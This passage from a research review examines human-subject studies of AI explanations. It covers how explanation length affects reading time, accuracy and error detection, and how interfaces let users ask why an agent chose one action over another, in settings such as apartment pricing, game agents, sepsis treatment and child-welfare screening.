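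The Tug of War tool's main limit is that its interface was built specifically for this game. *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, its makers' page in XAITK, an online collection of explainable-AI tools, describes this limit, along with benefits that are "believed to be domain-independent". The questions would be easy to reuse with another agent, but the tree might not be. People could check the Tug of War agent because it planned with bases, soldiers and buildings. Lam and colleagues point out that an agent may instead plan with features it has learned for itself, which have no agreed meaning. A user could not tell whether a state predicted by such an agent was possible, even after opening every branch of its tree.

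## Experiments that varied the length of explanations

Designers who call an explanation too long may mean that it takes too much time to read, that people give more wrong answers after reading it, or that it keeps them from noticing the system's mistakes. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot. The studies of game agents can't settle them, because people who saw more information usually saw different kinds of information too. Other researchers have kept the kind of explanation fixed and changed its length, mostly with systems much simpler than a game agent.

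### Apartment prices from two features or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Everyone estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, nearly always with a model's help. They could see eight properties of each apartment, such as its number of bedrooms, floor area and distance from the subway.

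One version of the model used only two of those properties:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for the remaining six properties. Some people saw the weights and the predicted price, and others saw only the price. In a model like this, multiplying a property's value by its weight gives that property's contribution to the price, so people who saw the weights had a feature attribution with either two or eight entries.

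The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the short formula gives $1,015,000 and the long one $957,560, so everyone saw $1.0 million. Any difference between the groups must therefore have come from how the researchers presented the model. But this also means that the six extra features added almost nothing to the model's accuracy, so the experiments measured the drawbacks of a longer list without the gain in accuracy that usually justifies one.

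The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of the four groups and another 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, people saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, a test of forward simulation. They then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the sale price.

People who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions much more accurately than the other groups did (p < .001). The published statistics imply a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. People who saw all eight weights did worst, so the advantage of seeing the weights disappeared when the list grew from two to eight. This doesn't prove that seeing eight weights is worse than seeing none, because the researchers noticed the result only afterwards and tested that group against the other three combined. Most people can do two easy multiplications in their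 heads, but probably few would attempt eight for every apartment.

The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to match typical American prices more closely, and the results were nearly the same. In a pilot for the third experiment, people who had seen the two weights gave estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned how much the model added for a bathroom.

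Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. The first two experiments found no significant difference in how closely people followed the two-feature model with visible workings and the eight-feature model with hidden ones (p = .50 and .63). On average, people would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, also found no significant difference using another measure, weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who goes from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1 million has moved half the distance and scores 0.5.

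In the first two experiments, people who saw eight weights followed the model less closely than the other groups (p = .018 and .012), and their price estimates were less accurate (p = .007 and p < .001). The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but the same pattern in two separate samples is reasonable evidence that the longest display was less helpful. Length may not be the only reason, because the eight-feature model also gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to account for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suggest that people may have taken this for a mistake.

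### Missing a mistake when the workings are visible

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a bad prediction. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, no matter how few bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The short formula values it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

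People who saw the workings corrected the price less than people who did not, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment (p = .003) and a third in the second (p < .001). This happened even though seeing the weight for bathrooms should make this mistake easier to catch. The researchers themselves used the weights to design the apartment.

The other unusual apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For this apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, although people who saw the model's workings gave estimates further from the actual sale price.

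The effect disappeared in the third experiment. Participants had estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model, and they could see their first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons for these results. The first is information overload, since people busy with the model's numbers may fail to notice that the apartment is odd. The second is anchoring, where a number someone has already seen pulls their next estimate towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those who knew the two weights had guessed the prediction accurately, so the number in front of them was far too high for the apartment. Those who could not see the model's workings had guessed too low, and they seem to have assumed that the model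 would allow for the strange layout.

The fourth experiment tested this account with 800 participants and only the two-feature model. It left out the guessing step to remove that anchor. Half the participants saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, asking them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the model's workings again corrected it less than people who didn't (p < .001 for each of two odd apartments). With the message, people generally corrected the model more, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

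The effect looks real, since it appeared in three of the four experiments, including the one without the anchor. The evidence that overload causes it is weaker. The message told people what was strange about the apartment, which would have helped them whether they had been overloaded or had trusted a formula they could follow. The gap also only shrank, from about 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16, for the stranger of the two apartments, which had three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

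A bigger problem for the overload account is that the number of features made little difference. The workings in the fourth experiment consisted of only two weights and a fixed adjustment, which is not much information. In the earlier experiments, the researchers saw no strong effect of feature count on whether people noticed the mistakes, so they dropped the eight-feature version. If the quantity of information were the cause, people should have missed the mistake more often with eight weights than with two.

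The cause may instead be where people direct their attention. Someone who can check a sum may do that rather than think about the apartment. Anderson and colleagues saw something similar in their game, where people who had only reward bars referred to the map less often when explaining their predictions. If attention is the cause, showing any attribution prominently would be a concern, whatever its length.

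These experiments therefore give little direct support to the claim that longer lists make errors harder to notice. They show that displaying a model's workings can have this effect even when the list is very short. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking them for their own estimate first, and hiding the workings until they ask to see them. The fourth experiment supports the warning. The third is consistent with asking for an estimate first, but it also changed several other steps. None of the experiments tested hiding the workings until users ask, which is the suggestion closest to Lin and colleagues' recommendation.

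### Seconds per line

The time people take to use an explanation is easier to study when they can follow the explanation exactly. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) used sets of if-then rules. A rule might state that if an alien is calm and the day is rainy, the alien wants vegetables or grains. The rules were about aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew, and every question involved a new alien with new rules. In one version the rules recommended meals, and in the other, medicines.

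Narayanan and colleagues showed people a set of rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and asked whether the recommendation followed from the rules. They varied the number of lines in the rules from two to ten and the number of terms in each conclusion from two to five. In separate experiments, they varied how many new concepts the rules introduced and how often the same conditions appeared. They recruited 600 people and analysed the answers of 452 who had passed the practice questions.

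Many of the same researchers repeated the work with more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). They also asked people to use the rules to make a recommendation, and to judge whether a recommendation would become right or wrong if one fact about the alien changed. They recruited 900 people and analysed data from 367. The table shows how many seconds each change to the explanation added to the time people took to answer correctly.

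| Change to the explanation | 2018, meals | 2018, medicines | 2019, meals | 2019, medicines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Naming the concepts instead of leaving them implicit | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

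Each new concept added more time than an extra line, term or repetition, and the effect of new concepts remained significant in all four columns after correction for the number of tests. The effect of extra lines remained significant in three, though the text and table in Lage and colleagues' paper are inconsistent about whether the exception was meals or medicines. The effect of repeating the conditions was significant only in the 2018 meal version. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers of rule sets, who have often tried to avoid repetition, should pay more attention to length and new concepts.

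Longer explanations take longer to read, but the added time per line varies. Going from two lines to ten added 26 to 30 seconds in 2018 and only 8 or 9 seconds in 2019. This may be because the 2019 figures are averages over three tasks, or because the rules were not identical. The task affected the time at least as much as the length did. In the 2019 experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed fact than to make a recommendation, which is more than the eight extra lines added.

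A designer can't use these figures to predict how long people would take to read a hundred attribution bars. Someone reading a set of rules can scan for the one that applies and ignore the rest. Attributions add up to a total, so a reader who wants to know whether the reasons for an action outweigh those against it must consider all of them or trust a summary, such as a minimal sufficient explanation. However, the reader can sort the bars by length, which has no equivalent in a set of rules.

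### Why named concepts were slower to read

People took 8 to 15 seconds longer to answer when the explanation defined names for repeated conditions, although the researchers had expected names to save time. For example, several rules might depend on whether an alien is coughing or checking the news. The designer can write "coughing or checking the news" in each rule, which leaves the concept implicit, or add a line that defines this condition as "windy" and use that word in the rules, which makes them shorter.

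The named version took longer partly because each definition adds a line. People saw three concepts on average, so it had about three more lines. At the rates in the table, those lines would add roughly 10 or 11 seconds in 2018, most of the gap. In 2019 they would add only 3 or 4 seconds of a gap of 8 to 13, so something else must also have slowed people down.

The most likely cause is the extra step in the named version. With the implicit version, a reader who knows that the alien is coughing can find that word in a rule and read off the conclusion. With the named version, they have to find the definition, remember that the alien counts as windy, and then search for a rule about windy aliens. Both groups of researchers suggest highlighting the relevant terms to make the search easier, which might remove the disadvantage.

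This result matters for long attribution lists because they can be shortened by putting features into named groups. It is a good reason to avoid obscure group names, but not to avoid groups. The name "windy" has nothing to do with coughing, and people used each definition for only one question. A Tug of War player would understand "threat to the bottom base" immediately and could use the same group for a whole game. Names like that could well save time, but these experiments did not test them.

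### When longer explanations lead to wrong answers

Length had much less effect on accuracy than on time. In 2019, none of the changes to the explanations significantly changed the share of correct answers. In 2018, most effects were also too small to be sure of. The exceptions were in the medicine version, where people made more mistakes as the number of lines grew but fewer as the number of new concepts grew. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that some kinds of difficulty make people think more carefully, which might explain why the two effects were opposite.

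The design of these experiments made a loss of accuracy hard to detect. The researchers told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so anyone who found a long explanation difficult could take more time. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions, nearly 60% of those recruited in 2019. Many of these people were probably rushing to get paid, but some may have found the rules hard to follow, and long explanations would be most likely to confuse that group.

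When Lage and colleagues asked for quick answers or set a time limit in their pilot studies, accuracy was much lower. People answered as time was running out rather than risk giving no answer. These pilots did not compare long and short explanations under a time limit, but Lage and colleagues expect that people would make more mistakes if they lacked the extra seconds that longer explanations take. A similar problem may explain some of the timeouts in Anderson and colleagues' game, where people with the fullest screen ran out of time most often.

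The apartment experiments provide better evidence that length can reduce accuracy, because people who saw eight weights predicted the model much less accurately than people who saw two. They could spend as long as they liked on each apartment, within an hour for the whole session, so time pressure is unlikely to be the main reason. The task probably explains the difference. A patient person will find the right rule among ten, but adding up eight weighted numbers takes arithmetic that most people would rather estimate. Long explanations are therefore most likely to cause wrong answers when people have to combine many entries or are short of time.

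### Short explanations that rely on memory

A designer can also shorten an explanation by leaving out what the reader already knows. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested this with an agent that moves around a maze in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022). (Sanjana Narayanan led this study, and Menaka Narayanan was the first author of the 2018 study.) The explanations were decision trees, diagrams in which the reader answers yes-or-no questions about the agent's position until they reach its action.

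A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. A contrastive tree gave an action only where the agent behaved differently from a character called Alice, and its other branches were labelled "same as Alice". People had memorised Alice's policy, which was to move up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and to stay put if something blocked the way. In a check halfway through, 98% remembered it. The contrastive trees described the agent's whole policy, unlike the bars of an RDX or IGX, which compare two actions in a single situation.

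The researchers prepared small trees with four or five endings and large trees with nine or ten. They generated policies for every combination of sizes, so that sometimes the complete tree was smaller and sometimes the contrastive one. Each person used both complete and contrastive trees to predict the agent's next move. The analysis covered 51 people and excluded 36 others who had failed the practice questions.

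People answered significantly faster with the complete tree than with the contrastive one when both were large (p < .001) and when the complete tree was the smaller of the two (p = .004). When both were small, people seemed faster with the complete tree and rated it as easier, but the difference in time just missed significance (p = .052). People took about the same time with a small contrastive tree as with a large complete one (p = .68), even though the contrastive tree had about half as many endings.

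The contrastive tree gave people less to read, but they had to remember what Alice would do and work out her move. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this extra effort may explain the result, though they did not test it separately. The same effort could slow down people who have to compare two actions on separate screens.

Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92%, with no significant differences. In the three conditions where the complete tree was no larger than the contrastive one, people using the complete tree were right more often, by 6 to 11 percentage points. With about 50 people in each comparison, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. Narayanan and colleagues also limited the trees to sizes that fit comfortably on a screen. They think contrastive trees might do better against complete trees that are too large to follow, which is when designers would most want them.

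### What a short list leaves out

All these results favour short explanations, at least for speed, but a short explanation may describe the model badly. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to measure how well it does so. The method ranks a model's features by the average size of their SHAP values, keeps only the top few, and fits a weighted sum of those features to the model's predictions. The resulting table gives each feature's weight and how uncertain that weight is. It also reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the weighted sum reproduces.

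They tried this on seven datasets, with a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) as the model. The last column shows how often the sign of a selected feature's weight was uncertain, meaning a reader could not tell from the table whether a higher value of the feature goes with a higher or lower prediction.

| Dataset | Variation reproduced | Features with no clear direction |
|---|---:|---:|
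| Power plant output | 98% | 0% |
| Air quality | 96% | 19% |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 93% | 12% |
| California house prices | 80% | 12% |
| Noise from aerofoils | 64% | 0% |
| Strength of concrete | 61% | 2% |
| Bicycle rentals | 40% | 36% |

A table of a few features described the power-plant model almost perfectly, but the same kind of table left 60% of the variation in the bicycle model unexplained. A designer can't tell from the length of the list how well it describes the model. Showing the fidelity next to the list would help, much as showing the true total helps with a minimal sufficient explanation.

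Leaving out features causes only some of this loss. The aerofoil data has five input features, so a table with five rows would include all of them, and the missing 36% would have to come from describing the model with straight lines. The bicycle model may have a similar problem. If people rent fewer bicycles in both very cold and very hot weather, temperature can matter a lot even though its effect has no single direction. Kim and colleagues prove that a feature can rank first by SHAP and still get a weight of zero. In an artificial test where they knew the correct answer, more than half of the selected features had no clear direction.

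The weights in a short table can also be unstable. When Kim and colleagues repeatedly resampled the California data, the weights changed by an average of 65% of their original size. For the other six datasets, the average change was between 1% and 13%. Two analysts who used slightly different samples of California houses could therefore show their users quite different explanations.

Straight lines are easy to read but often inaccurate, so a designer might use curves only for the features that need them. COGAM, a method by Abdul and colleagues (2020), applies this idea to a generalised additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds up the curves' heights to make a prediction. COGAM replaces some curves with straight lines and leaves out some features. To estimate how hard the graphs are to read, Abdul and colleagues counted the visual pieces a reader must take in, and checked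 this count against reading times. They found that COGAM could make the graphs easier to read without losing accuracy, or make the model more accurate without making the graphs harder to read.

Limiting the effort needed to read an explanation, as COGAM does, is a better way to decide on its length than setting a fixed number of features. One jagged curve may take more effort to read than three straight lines, so a list of five features can be harder to read than a list of eight. But COGAM changes the model as well as the display, as Kulesza and colleagues did for sorting email, so it is harder to apply to a finished agent whose behaviour depends on a neural network.

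### Lists of 27 to 90 features

Most of these experiments used explanations with ten entries or fewer, but current methods can return many more. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) counted the features that SHAP and VoTE-XAI, a logic-based method, included in their explanations of security alerts on mobile networks. The comparison used 268 alerts from three datasets, all cases where a model had correctly detected an attack in network traffic.

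| Features available to the model | Features named by SHAP | Features named by VoTE-XAI |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 |
| 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 |
| 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 |

The SHAP counts include every feature that pushed the model towards raising the alert, however slightly. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted them all to avoid choosing an arbitrary cut-off. An analyst could ignore the smallest contributions, so 90 overstates the number of features worth reading.

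VoTE-XAI starts with the values of all the features and tries removing them one at a time. It removes a feature if the model would raise the same alert whatever values that feature and those already removed had. When it can't remove any more, the remaining values are enough to guarantee the alert. This is similar to Khan and colleagues' strict test for a sufficient explanation.

A drawback of the shorter lists is that an analyst who sees one list of six features might take them for the only reasons for an alert. VoTE-XAI leaves unnecessary features out of each list, but the same alert can have many different lists that explain it equally well. For the two smaller datasets, the method found hundreds per alert. Finding every list for the largest dataset took about 17 hours for a single type of attack, so showing them all would be impractical there.

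Cutting a SHAP list to the same length would not give the same explanation. All of SHAP's top-ranked features also appeared in VoTE-XAI's lists, but most of those lists also included features with SHAP values close to zero. For example, in alerts about one kind of network scan, the total number of bytes appeared in about 92% of VoTE-XAI's explanations but had an average SHAP value of about zero. Both methods can be right, because a feature may contribute almost nothing in typical traffic but still be necessary for a guarantee that covers unusual values. An interface that shows only the top of a SHAP list will leave out such features, and users won't realise that anything is missing unless they know what SHAP values measure.

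Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani measured how long the lists were, how consistent they were, and how long they took to compute, but not how well a security analyst would understand them. Even VoTE-XAI's lists for the largest dataset are about three to four times as long as the longest set of rules in the alien experiments, and the SHAP lists are up to nine times as long, so applying the results of those experiments to lists of that size would be a guess.

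The names of the features may be as much of an obstacle as their number. One feature in the largest dataset is called "gsm-a-oddevenind-unmaskedvalue". The documentation for the dataset with 92 features was incomplete, so Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani had to work out what some of the names meant before they could interpret the explanations. They found that "Rate" and "Load" were both the total number of bits per second. An analyst who didn't know this could count the same fact as two reasons for an alert. A designer can merge the two under a plain name before deciding what to hide, which would shorten the list without losing information.

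## Asking about other actions

An explanation can be much shorter when the user chooses the comparison. Someone who expected a robot to pick up a box can ask why it drove past, and the interface has to explain only two actions in one situation. Lin and colleagues recommended letting people explore different actions this way, but it works only if people can tell which actions are worth asking about. Later studies provide little evidence on whether they can, because the researchers usually chose the situations or told people what fault to look for.

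### How PolicyExplainer answers a question

In *Why?* (2022), Mishra, Soni and colleagues describe PolicyExplainer, an interface for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. After consulting three researchers, they decided that users should choose which explanations to open, since seeing every condition behind an action might be too much to take in. They tried the interface on three small problems: a taxi that delivers a passenger, an agent that recommends HIV drugs, and StackBot, a robot that collects boxes.

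| Problem | States | Actions | Action values | Possible "why not" questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Taxi | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| HIV drugs | 568 | 4 | 2,272 | 1,704 |
| StackBot | 10,368 | 6 | 62,208 | 51,840 |

The last column has one question for each action that the agent rejects in each state.

The screen has eight linked panels. Two bar charts show how often the agent takes each action and how often it receives each reward. A map of the policy draws every state as a dot, puts states with similar features close together, and colours each dot by the agent's choice. Next to it is a list of 50 states in order of "criticality":

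criticality(s) = highest Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a)

A high number means that the agent would lose a lot by acting at random in that state. When the user selects states from the list, another panel shows their features. The user can also open a panel that shows the path the agent would take from any of these states. A grid shows the expected future reward for each action in the selected states, with one coloured rectangle per action and a border around the agent's choice. The last panel shows the answers to the user's questions.

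The user clicks the agent's choice on the grid to ask why the agent would take that action. The user drags from that choice to another rectangle to ask why the agent would not take the other action instead, and clicks an action's icon at the side to ask when the agent takes that action.

Mishra and colleagues produce the answers by fitting a decision tree that copies the agent's choices. For "why", the software shows the conditions on the path through the tree to the agent's action, such as the positions of the taxi and the passenger. For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and shows the conditions for both actions together. For "when", it shows the three sets of conditions that cover the most states.

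These answers describe where the agent switches from one action to another. Unlike reward bars or an IGX, they do not show what it expects to gain or lose by switching. They also describe the tree rather than the agent. The tree matched at least 99% of the agent's choices, but at 99% it would still be wrong in about 100 of StackBot's states. The "why not" answers also depend on how the designer scales the features, because a feature measured in thousands will dominate the search for a similar state.

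### Why StackBot left a box behind

Mishra and colleagues demonstrate the interface with an imaginary user, Gary. StackBot has to take two boxes to a goal on a 4-by-4 grid. It can hold both boxes at once, but the researchers trained it to carry only one at a time, and Gary does not know this.

Gary selects some states and looks at the path the robot would take from one of them. The robot is already carrying a box when it reaches a second box, but it leaves the second box and continues to the goal. He loads this moment, State 4950, into the grid and sees that picking up the box has only a slightly lower value than moving east. He then drags from "move east" to "pick up box".

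The answer shows that the robot moves east when it has room for one more box and there is a box to the left of the goal. It picks up a box when it has room for two, which means it is holding nothing. Gary wants to know whether this is always true, so he clicks the icon for picking up a box. The new answer confirms that the robot picks up a box only when it is holding nothing.

This reduces 62,208 action values to a rule that is easy to understand. But Gary knew what to ask only because he had watched the robot go past a box. The list of critical states might not have led him to State 4950, since criticality compares the best action with the average, not with the action a person would expect. He could also have found the rule without State 4950 if he had started by asking when the robot picks up boxes.

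Gary learns the robot's rule but not the reason for it. Reward bars for the same two actions might have shown what the robot expected to lose by carrying a second box.

### Comparing the interface with text

Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with written explanations from an earlier method by Hayes and Shah. Each student studied nine answers about the taxi in each interface. Mishra and colleagues chose the states in advance and timed how long the students took to say they understood.

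| Question | PolicyExplainer, seconds | Text, seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Why? | 39.7 | 97.8 |
| Why not? | 58.5 | 86.9 |
| When? | 56.2 | 55.8 |

The text times leave out several trials that students gave up on, so the real advantage of PolicyExplainer was probably larger. In the trials they completed, the students interpreted every answer correctly with either interface. They also rated PolicyExplainer significantly easier to understand and more trustworthy. For understanding and mental effort, the lowest rating for PolicyExplainer was better than the highest rating for text.

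The comparison does not show that pictures are better than words. The text listed every condition that applied to a question, while PolicyExplainer showed at most three sets of conditions for a "when" question and one set for each action in the other answers. A short written answer might have done as well.

The students then explored all three problems freely for ten minutes. All of them found StackBot the most interesting because its behaviour surprised them. Two of the ten asked for a tutorial or user guide, although everyone had received hands-on training and a researcher was there to help. People who had to learn the eight panels alone would probably need more guidance.

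Three HIV researchers also tried the interface. They decided what to investigate while a visualization expert operated the controls, so their positive comments are weak evidence of how easily a clinician could use it. One suggested replacing the action values with confidence values, and another wanted more annotations for people without a computer science background.

### Showing what would have changed the agent's mind

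PolicyExplainer answers "why not" questions with conditions under which the agent would have acted differently. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, instead show a picture of such a situation. They use a world model, a network that predicts how the world will change after an action, to predict what would follow the action the user wanted. A second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order, then works backwards to the situation in which the agent would have chosen that action.

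They tested the pictures with 70 people recruited online. In each of four videos, an agent failed to make coffee properly in a game kitchen because the researchers had moved, removed or blocked something. Everyone saw four snapshots from each video, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected at each of those moments. All 70 were then asked to identify the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

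People who saw the expected scenes identified 64.9% of the causes, compared with 26.5% for the other 33 participants. They also reported less mental effort, and the two groups took about the same time. Accuracy varied widely between the videos. Among people who saw the expected scenes, 86% found the cause when the researchers had moved an essential object, but only 27% did when the researchers had removed an object the recipe did not need.

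The extra pictures clearly helped, but the task suited them unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen, so the expected scene was close to a picture of that kitchen before anyone interfered with it. Participants could find the cause by comparing two images. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped as much, but no group in the experiment saw one. Participants also asked no questions. The researchers picked the moment when the agent first went wrong, along with three random moments.

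A person may also want to ask about a strategy rather than a single action. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) addresses this for MicroRTS, a simplified strategy game. The game's map has 256 squares with 27 features each, or 6,912 numbers at any moment. *CausalXRL* replaces these numbers with counts that experts chose, such as the number of enemy barracks. For every pair of counts, the software estimates how a change in one affects the other when the remaining counts stay the same, and draws an arrow between them if the effect is clearly positive or negative.

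One graph summarises these effects across many games, and another shows their strength in a particular situation, so the user can ask what would happen if one count were different. In a qualitative study, experts found the system useful for inspecting high-level strategies, but this does not show that they understood the agent correctly. The estimates also assume that the counts include everything relevant. For example, the soldiers' positions could affect several counts at once, but a count of soldiers does not record their positions.

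### Alternatives for patients with sepsis

Doctors often disagree about how best to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI Clinician, an agent that learned from hospital records, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It assigns patients to 750 states and can choose among 25 dose combinations, which gives up to 18,750 action values.

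Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt this agent from the records of 18,143 patients and tested its advice with 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat four patients from hospital records while thinking aloud. The researchers varied the order of the patients but always presented the four displays in the same order:

1. No advice from the agent.
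2. A written recommendation.
3. The recommendation with a chart of five features that explained how the agent had classified the patient.
4. The recommendation with five treatments ranked by the agent's estimated value, in colours that showed how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

The clinicians could compare the five treatments in the last display but could not add another or ask why one ranked above the next. The study therefore tested whether seeing alternatives helps, but did not test the effect of asking about them.

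Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with text alone (p = .018), and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (p < .001). However, their confidence in the treatments they chose did not differ significantly across the four displays (p = .11). They rated cases 1.08 points harder with the ranked treatments than with no advice (p = .003). Tiredness may explain part of that difference, because the ranked treatments always came last.

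Neither kind of explanation had much effect on what the clinicians did. They chose the same treatment as the agent in about 42% of decisions with any form of advice, compared with 33% when they had seen no advice. Each display was used for only 24 decisions, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Agreement was also likely to be low because Sivaraman and colleagues had selected cases in which the agent's advice differed from common practice.

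Simple agreement was a poor measure because, according to the interviews, half of the clinicians accepted parts of the advice and changed the rest. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---:|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision without it |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | Either accepted it completely or overruled it |
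| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

One clinician who negotiated had planned to give vasopressors but switched to fluids after seeing that few others had chosen vasopressors for similar patients. Other clinicians disliked the information about common practice because it might lead inexperienced doctors to copy common mistakes.

Another clinician, who went on to reject the advice, asked why low blood urea would favour fluids over vasopressors. This is a "why not" question, which the clinician could not answer from the feature chart. The chart showed why the agent had put the patient in a particular state, but the preference for fluids came from the action values for that state.

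Some of the alternatives clinicians considered were not among the agent's 25 actions. One clinician would have started with fluids and added vasopressors a couple of hours later if the patient did not respond, but the agent makes one recommendation for each four-hour period. Eleven clinicians wanted to gather more information at the bedside, for instance by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluids would help. Even an interface that let them query every action could not have compared these plans with the recommended one. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that future systems compare starting two treatments at the same time against starting them one after the other.

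### Asking to see what the agent does

People can also ask to see how an agent behaves in certain situations. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) finds video clips of an agent that match a user's description. When the agent is a car on a motorway, the user describes the car's situation at the start and end of the clip and what should change or stay the same in between. A query might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The software translates the query into a logical formula and searches a library of recorded driving for clips that satisfy it.

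Amitai and colleagues first let people write requests in their own words, but many were too vague to search for, such as "The Frog can jump longer" in a different game. They replaced free text with menus, which allow 30,000 queries for the driving task.

Forty people recruited online learned the system in about ten minutes and then matched queries with clips and written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% of the answers were correct, where guessing would get 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the menus for what happens during a clip. People without training in logic could therefore use the menus fairly well, but this study did not test whether they could come up with useful queries.

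A second study tested that better. Thirteen graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning looked for the event that made a car start trying to crash into others. The event was the car being in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Eight students could query for clips, and five watched a fixed series selected by HIGHLIGHTS, the same kind of method that Septon and colleagues tested with reward bars. Everyone first saw two clips of the fault and suggested a cause, then used their system to check it.

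Four of the eight students with queries gave the exact cause in their final answer, compared with one of the five with fixed clips. A difference this large would arise by chance more than half the time, so the final scores are weak evidence, and how the students worked is more informative. Those with queries could ask for cases that might disprove their idea, such as clips of the car above another car in a different lane. Six of the eight revised their first suggestion, and four of those six improved their score. Students with fixed clips complained that they could not find the cases they needed, and three of them abandoned the correct answer for one that was only partly right.

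Amitai and colleagues gave the students a large advantage by telling them that the agent tried to crash and showing them two examples. An ordinary user would first have to notice that something was wrong. The system also returns only recorded behaviour, so a search for a dangerous manoeuvre might find nothing, either because the agent never does it or because the situation never came up in the recordings.

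### Faults that nobody asks about

Asking every possible question is impractical, even for a toy problem. Students took 58.5 seconds to understand a "why not" answer about the taxi. At that rate, understanding the answers to all 51,840 such questions about StackBot would take more than 840 hours. Users could therefore miss a serious fault even if the interface perfectly answers every question they ask.

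Broader questions help because a user can ask them without already suspecting a specific fault. StackBot has only six actions, and PolicyExplainer shows only the three most common sets of conditions for each, so a user could ask when it takes every action and get at most 18 sets. One of the answers would reveal that StackBot never picks up a second box. But a fault in rare situations could still be missing from all six answers.

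A fixed procedure, such as the one in AAR/AI, can prompt people to question decisions that they would otherwise accept. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with clips from HIGHLIGHTS and then use their own queries to investigate what they notice. In their second study, four of the five students who saw fixed clips included the exact cause in their first suggestions, compared with two of the eight who used queries. The groups were too small to show that the clips were responsible, but seeing a varied selection of behaviour could well give people better ideas about what to ask.

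The method for choosing those first examples can also miss important states. HIGHLIGHTS selects states with large gaps between the agent's action values, as does PolicyExplainer for its list of critical states. Both would probably have missed the undefended base in Tabatabai and colleagues' Tug of War example, because the agent rated most of its purchases almost equally.

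## Long feature lists shown in parts

Some users have little time to think of questions. In one Colorado county, teams of child-welfare screeners spend only five to ten minutes on most cases when deciding whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. It uses 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports about the child, and past involvement with the courts.

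In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) first watched 19 social workers and supervisors use a risk score with no explanation on old cases. When the score conflicted with their own judgement, the teams sometimes ignored it and sometimes guessed at the reasons behind it. The researchers then built Sibyl, a tool that explains the score. Its main screen is a table with one row per feature, showing the feature's category, its value for this child and a bar for its SHAP contribution. Red bars mark features that raise the risk score, and blue bars mark features that lower it.

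The finished table first shows the ten features that contribute most, and a button reveals the rest. Screeners can sort the table by contribution in either direction. When the full list is open, they can also search it by name or filter it by category, such as demographics or referral history. Another button puts risk factors and protective factors side by side, as the screeners already did in their discussions.

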